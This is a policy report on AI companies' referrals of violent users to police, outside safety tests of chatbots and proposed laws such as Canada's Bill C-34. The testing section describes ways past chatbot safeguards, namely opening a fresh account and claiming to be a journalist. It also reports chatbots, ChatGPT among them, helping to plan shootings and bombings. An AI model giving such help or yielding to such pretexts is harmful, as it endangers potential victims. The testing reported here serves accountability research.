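OpenAI published its first known total of referrals to law enforcement on 30 October. It did not break the figure down by country or agency, or give the number of arrests or a total for an earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Neither OpenAI nor the RCMP appears to have published the number of referrals to Canadian police.

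Two hundred referrals in three months is a little over two a day, or roughly one for every four million of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users. At that rate, Canada would produce only about ten referrals a quarter even if all of its roughly 41 million people used ChatGPT. The total does not show how many accounts like the shooter's OpenAI would have had to report in June 2025.

The total is also hard to interpret. A rise next quarter could mean that OpenAI is catching more people who are dangerous, that it has loosened its criteria further, or that more people are using ChatGPT. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how many accounts reviewers considered and what the police found when they followed up.

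OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. Police held the man for 54 days, until 13 August, and his lawyer denies his guilt. He must have been arrested in June, before the third quarter began, so this referral cannot be one of that quarter's 200. The other report was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida.

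More details are public about a case that ended in a guilty plea in August. A 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Deputies checked on the woman, who had saved many threatening messages he had sent her. He admitted three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation instead of prison.

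This referral was probably useful, but it doesn't test the looser criteria. The man named his target, set a deadline and claimed to have bought guns, which would probably have met the old criteria too. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a South Korean article, reports that his lawyer later said he owned no guns, and dates the threats to March. If that date is right, his deadline had passed before the sheriff's office received the messages. It is unclear whether OpenAI or the FBI was responsible for the delay.

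In the Florida case, deputies saw what the man had typed but not what ChatGPT had answered. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that the same was true of his client's chats. The user's words may be enough for an officer to decide whether to visit someone. But ChatGPT's replies would help in judging how serious the person was, because they would show whether the chatbot had been calming them down or writing the violent parts itself.

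### Outside tests of ChatGPT

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published their test of ten chatbots in March 2026. The researchers had run it the previous November and December with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They tried 18 scenarios, such as a school shooting or a political assassination, and added clues that the user meant harm. ChatGPT was one of the eight chatbots that helped more often than not. In one school scenario, it supplied maps of a high-school campus, Security Management reported.

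The clues make the results worse for the companies, because they gave the chatbots more reason for suspicion than an ordinary question about guns would. But the percentages depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose. Gizmodo called the findings "limited in their scope and statistical rigor". They are better evidence that ChatGPT often failed such tests in late 2025 than of a precise failure rate.

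Mark Follman of Mother Jones ran a smaller test on 14 April 2026, seven weeks after O'Leary's letter. He opened a free account, used ChatGPT's voice mode and asked for help practising with a rifle. ChatGPT became cautious when he said he would not be shooting at a range. He then set up a new account in about a minute and tried again. Over about 20 minutes, ChatGPT helped him prepare for a shooting with panicking bystanders and police who fired back, and praised his ideas. He never said outright that he planned to kill anyone.

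ChatGPT later refused Follman's question about a different kind of attack, but answered when he said he was a journalist doing research. The same explanation soon stopped working. A threat-assessment expert who read the full exchange told Follman that the guardrails were sporadic at best. OpenAI declined to discuss the results or to say whether its software had flagged the account.

The test involved one reporter and one successful conversation, so it can't show how often ChatGPT fails. He doesn't name the model, and voice mode may have used a different one from typed chats. The test does show that ChatGPT's caution in the first conversation did not carry over to the new account, even though the same person asked much the same questions. OpenAI had not banned the first account, so the test doesn't show how well the company detects banned users.

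That spring, the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. It randomly assigned each chatbot to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced what the GAO called "verified, feasible attacks", as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reported on 18 November. Each chatbot took under 12 hours once the testers had got round its safeguards.

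The GAO labeled individual results with letters instead of chatbot names, so its summary doesn't show whether ChatGPT did better or worse than the others. Its investigators were also persistent adults with a plan and expert advice, more like a determined attacker than a teenager moving from one fantasy to the next. OpenAI's competitors had the same problem. Even Claude, which had refused most often in the March study, gave the GAO's testers a plan.

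In November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models. The March study certainly covers older models, and the spring tests very likely do too. No outside group appears to have published a comparable test of how the GPT-6 models handle violent requests. They may be much better at recognising disguised requests, but this should be tested rather than assumed.

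The newest outside test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" after testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after its launch. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parents received no alerts. The published summary deals with harm to oneself, so it doesn't show whether the separate alerts about violence work, but it is a reason not to assume they do.

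### Would the October limits have affected the shooter?

OpenAI wrote on 30 October that its new limits would begin to roll out "in the next few weeks". All the tests described here came earlier, so there is no independent evidence yet on how the limits perform. Several of them match what the shooter reportedly did.

ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. The shooter's last chats were reportedly about the timing of well-known attacks. The change applies whatever the user's reason for asking, so it also affects historians and novelists, even when the information is easy to find elsewhere. Constantin reported that people can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs.

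If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also become more careful with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). This change seems the most relevant to the help with the gun part, because the shooter's messages about the part reportedly did not mention hurting anyone, but her other chats did. A stricter rule for teenagers covers weapons even without warning signs. It might not have applied to her, because she was 17 or 18 by then and OpenAI would have had to predict that she was under 18.

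If a user seems fixated on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and after several such chats OpenAI may pause the account for a while. The shooter had at least 39 conversations that imagined a mass shooting, so a working version of this system should have stopped her many times. But the expert who read Follman's test said that young attackers often have mixed feelings, and that someone should ask what is wrong and urge them to tell an adult. A chatbot that ends the conversation can't do that, though it could first direct the user to someone who can.

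The shooter also had two accounts. A system that assesses users by their recent chats starts over with each new account, as Follman's second attempt suggests. Unless OpenAI has become better at linking accounts, a user whose account it pauses could open another, and the earlier warning signs would not carry over. Parents, too, receive alerts only if the teenager is using the linked account.

### What Anthropic, Google and Meta say they do

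OpenAI currently has the firmest written policy of the four. It says it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk. Google says in its policy on government requests that it "may" give an agency information if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and gives school shootings as an example. Meta says in its rules on violence that it works with law enforcement when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety.

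Google and Meta wrote those policies for their services in general. Neither appears to have published criteria for private conversations with a chatbot, where no other user can see and report a threat. Meta's policy matters more because Meta AI helped in 97% of its responses in the March study.

Anthropic has reported at least two users to the police this year but has not published its threshold for doing so, as Brinsa complained in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Its chatbot, Claude, did best in the March study, discouraging the supposed attacker in 76% of responses. A user who threatens violence may therefore get a firmer refusal from Claude than from ChatGPT, but has less idea when Anthropic would call the police.

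## Should the law require AI companies to report threats?

There is a good case for a law that makes an AI company call the police when its reviewers have read a user's messages and suspect the user may kill someone. The case for making companies search every conversation for such users is much weaker. Neither Canada nor the United States appears to have either kind of law. Canada's Parliament is considering a bill under which a regulator would advise companies on when to contact the police, but a company could probably ignore the advice without penalty.

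### Canada's Bill C-34

After federal ministers met OpenAI in February, press reports suggested that Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, might push companies to report more of what they found in private chats (Geist, 2026). Attention turned to the Online Harms Act, an earlier bill that had died in Parliament in 2025. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued that it was the wrong tool for regulating chatbots.

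Owen and Hayes (2026), two researchers at McGill University, disagreed. On the day of the February meeting, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, they urged ministers to revise the old bill to include chatbots. They pointed out that Canada was the only G7 country without a digital safety regulator. But they warned against focusing on reports to the police, which they thought would raise privacy and constitutional problems and neglect how companies design their chatbots.

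According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the government reconvened its expert group on online safety from March to May. It introduced the bill on 10 June. Most of the public argument has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. It would also regulate large chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules.

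Under section 17 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Commission must issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the police (the RCMP). The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI says it used in June 2025, because the danger doesn't have to be imminent. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in R. v. Chehil (2013) that reasonable suspicion requires a reasonable possibility based on objective facts, not a probability.

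The word "should" is the weakness, because following these guidelines isn't on the bill's list of what a chatbot company must do to meet its duty to act responsibly. A company that ignored the guidelines and didn't report a threat would therefore probably not face the bill's penalties, which can reach C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*. Regulations could perhaps make reporting compulsory, since section 52 obliges companies to follow any regulations on how to handle users who express an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety group, had reason to warn that the bill's effectiveness depends on details still to come, as The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reported.

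Several other provisions bear on what happened at OpenAI:

- **Interrupting the chat.** If a user expresses an intention to kill, the chatbot must stop and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a human being.
- **Publishing the numbers.** Each company must disclose its criteria for contacting the police, "if any", and how many reports it made to which agencies. OpenAI has so far published only a single quarterly total.
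- **Protecting staff.** Employees can complain to the Commission in confidence. But only "a person in Canada" may complain, and the plaintiffs say nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account was in California.

The bill is in committee. The House of Commons debated it in October, and its heritage committee planned to begin hearings the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). The culture minister, Marc Miller, told reporters on 1 December that he was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). As of 5 December, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*).

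The government has a majority, so some version of the bill is likely to pass. If it does, cabinet would decide when it takes effect, and the Commission would have to write the guidelines. Geist counts dozens of important issues that the bill leaves to later regulations. One MP claimed that settling them all in the bill itself would take 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible.

British Columbia is suing without waiting for Ottawa to act, and is asking a court to order OpenAI to change how it handles violent chats. OpenAI could face penalties for disobeying such an order, whereas the federal guidelines seem to have none. But the order would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could still set their own thresholds.

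### What the United States and Europe have done

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, Bond reported. The state accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and of failing to warn users that it could be dangerous. Because the suit concerns what OpenAI tells users, a win for Florida would not require the company to warn the police about a dangerous user. The state's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting.

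American legislators have mostly focused on the danger chatbots pose to their own users. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companies to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a second bill would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage violence, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New Hampshire did pass a law against encouraging a child to commit an imminent violent crime, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. That law requires intent, which will be hard to prove when software wrote the words.

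Another Californian bill, AB 1988, comes closer to the facts of Tumbler Ridge. It covers any "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates that a user intends to harm themselves or others. CalMatters' *AB 1988* records the bill on the Assembly floor on 21 May 2026. As written then, it would require the operator of a companion chatbot to respond to such a statement by showing the user a warning and pausing the conversation. From 2028, the operator would also have to send information to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. Nothing in the bill's summary requires anyone to tell the police, even if a user announces a massacre.

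In Congress, the GUARD Act would make it a crime to offer a chatbot that solicits minors to commit violence, with fines of up to $250,000 per offence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April, Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* reported. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. A teenager's violent messages to a model that is working normally don't fit that description.

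In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a likely crime against someone's life or safety. The drafters had in mind companies that store what users post, such as social networks, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

### The case for a duty

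Hardly anyone outside OpenAI can see a threat that a user types into ChatGPT, so if the company stays silent, probably nobody else will ever know about it. OpenAI chose to stay silent in June 2025, and no Canadian regulator could examine that decision, as Owen and Hayes complained.

A company also has its own reasons to report too little. It pays for the reviewers and loses the trust of users it reports by mistake, while the people harmed when it doesn't report a threat are often not its customers. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that those checking the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

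OpenAI could reply that it loosened its criteria without any law forcing it to, and that more than 200 referrals in three months show that it takes threats seriously. Lawsuits and bad publicity also put pressure on it. But it could tighten the criteria again without anyone's approval, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have not published any for chatbots. A company that reports more users than its rivals do could also lose users who value secrecy to those rivals. A legal minimum for every large chatbot would reduce that disadvantage.

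### Privacy, silence, bias and false alarms

Jenin Younes, a civil rights attorney, argues that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights and privacy, Kitson reported. In the United States, her argument would probably rest on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. As a private company, OpenAI may scan its own service, but if a law required the scanning, a court could treat it as a government search. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court treated railways' drug and alcohol tests of their workers as government searches, including tests that federal rules allowed but didn't require.

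The best answer to Younes is to require reports without requiring searches. American law already requires internet companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to look for it. In United States v. Rosenow (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the companies' own searches remained private searches rather than government ones. Canada has a similar reporting law.

Bill C-34 only partly follows this pattern. Under section 12, companies need not proactively search for harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill unless software has recognised that intention, so the bill seems to require automatic screening of conversations, even if no employee reads them.

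Another worry is that people in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it might report what they say to the authorities. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes this argument and adds that the bill would have chatbots refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the RCMP. That misreads the clause, which requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service and doesn't require the company to send anyone the conversation. Frightened users may not know this, though, and may still hold back.

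Some evidence from therapy supports this worry. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that had imposed a duty to warn on therapists with states that had not, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided violent patients. One study can't settle the matter, because states differ in many other ways and Edwards could not observe what happened in therapy sessions. But the result is a reason to keep any duty narrow. Section 17 already leaves out people who are a danger only to themselves. OpenAI currently reports some users under criteria it hasn't fully published, and a clear legal limit might reassure people more than that does.

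Chinmayi Sharma's warning about bias concerns the software that selects whose messages a reviewer sees. A classifier learns the mistakes of the people who labelled its examples. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that software trained on widely used collections of tweets was up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A threat detector could make similar errors with slang or rap lyrics. Those errors would then affect people who may have more to fear from a police visit. In New Brunswick, an officer killed Chantel Moore, an Indigenous woman, during a wellness check.

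This bias is a serious objection to automatic reports, but a weaker one to a duty that begins only after a person has read the messages in context. The bias also exists under the voluntary system, where nobody outside the company can measure it. A law could make companies test their error rates for different groups and publish the results. Under C-34, the Commission must consider whether a social media service's safety measures discriminate, but the sections on chatbots contain no such test. The Commission would have to take equality rights into account when it wrote the guidelines on calling the police.

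Finally, a duty to report could send the police too many reports about people who would never have hurt anyone, since real attackers are so rare. Fines would make this worse if a company could be punished for failing to make a report but not for making useless ones. American banks, casinos and other businesses that handle money face roughly these incentives when reporting suspicious transactions, and they filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has similarly warned that fear of fines under C-34 could lead platforms to suppress lawful expression, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026).

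Legislators can reduce over-reporting by punishing companies that lack a proper review process or ignore its results, but not those that make honest misjudgements. OpenAI currently makes a little over two referrals a day worldwide, which is not many. A legal duty to report would increase that number, though nobody knows by how much.

### Which rule would have produced a report in June 2025?

OpenAI employees had read the shooter's flagged messages, and the plaintiffs allege that two of them thought she posed a credible threat. Nothing published so far shows that she named a victim or a date.

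| Rule | Would OpenAI have called the police? |
|---|---|
| A duty limited to named victims or specific plans | Probably not |
| Permission to report, without a duty | No |
| Notice to users | No |
| An independent body that screens cases | Quite possibly, if OpenAI had to send it the case |
| Guidelines like those in C-34 | Possibly, but OpenAI could have refused |
| A binding duty when reviewers suspect a risk to life | Very likely, if the plaintiffs are right about the reviewers |

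A duty limited to **named victims or specific plans** would be the easiest to apply and cause the fewest mistaken reports. It would cover someone like the Florida woman who told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. But it is close to the threshold OpenAI says it was already using, so the company could have obeyed the law without reporting the shooter. That conclusion would change if the logs due for release on 8 December show that the shooter named her old school.

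OpenAI had roughly **permission without a duty** to report. American law didn't stop it from giving the RCMP at least the user's name. Canada's federal privacy law also lets a company disclose personal information when an emergency threatens someone's life, provided it promptly notifies the person whose information it disclosed in writing. Legislators could add protection from lawsuits over mistaken reports. That might reassure a company worried about being sued, but OpenAI has never said that fear of a lawsuit by the user was why it didn't contact police.

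**Notice to users** is worthwhile in itself. Kitson reported that supporters say people should at least know whether a company is monitoring them and when it might share their data with the police. Notice alone would not have led anyone to check on the shooter, and it might have made her more careful about what she typed.

Telling a user about a report after the company has made it is riskier. If OpenAI had told the shooter before officers arrived, she could have hidden any guns in the house. Bill C-34 forbids social media companies to tell users about reports, and the technology blog Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* objects that this secrecy could help a future government abuse its power. The bill's chatbot sections contain no such ban, which may be an oversight.

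Some people, whom Kitson does not name, propose **an independent body** that would set reporting rules, assess threats and manage the sharing of data while protecting users' anonymity. Kitson gives no details, but OpenAI could, for example, send messages without the user's name to specialists, who would ask for the name only if they were worried. This would answer Sharma's complaint that AI companies lack the expertise to judge threats, and it would take the decision away from executives with a business to protect.

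The result in June 2025 would have depended on who chose the cases. If OpenAI had to send every case that its reviewers wanted to report, the shooter's would have reached the specialists. If its leaders could choose, they could have held hers back. Because the cases would be anonymous, the specialists would also have had no name to give the police, and so could not have learned the most worrying facts (the fire, the hospital stays and the seized guns). A workable version would probably have to let them check police records early, which would reduce privacy. It would also need strong security, since the body would hold some of users' most disturbing messages.

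Guidelines like those in C-34 would have made it harder for OpenAI to defend not reporting the account. If trained reviewers thought the threat was credible, there were very likely reasonable grounds to suspect a risk to life. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today also suggests that the account would have met a looser test. But the guidelines would be addressed to the company, not its reviewers, so the leaders who allegedly overruled the staff in June could still have done so.

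**A binding duty** could close that gap by requiring companies to report a case whenever its reviewers suspect a risk to someone else's life, and by barring executives from overruling them for commercial reasons. This version is the most likely to have led OpenAI to report the shooter to the RCMP, and it wouldn't have required the company to read any more messages. Its main flaw is that a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers or discouraging them from writing down their suspicions. The law would therefore also need minimum standards for review, with inspections to check that companies meet them.
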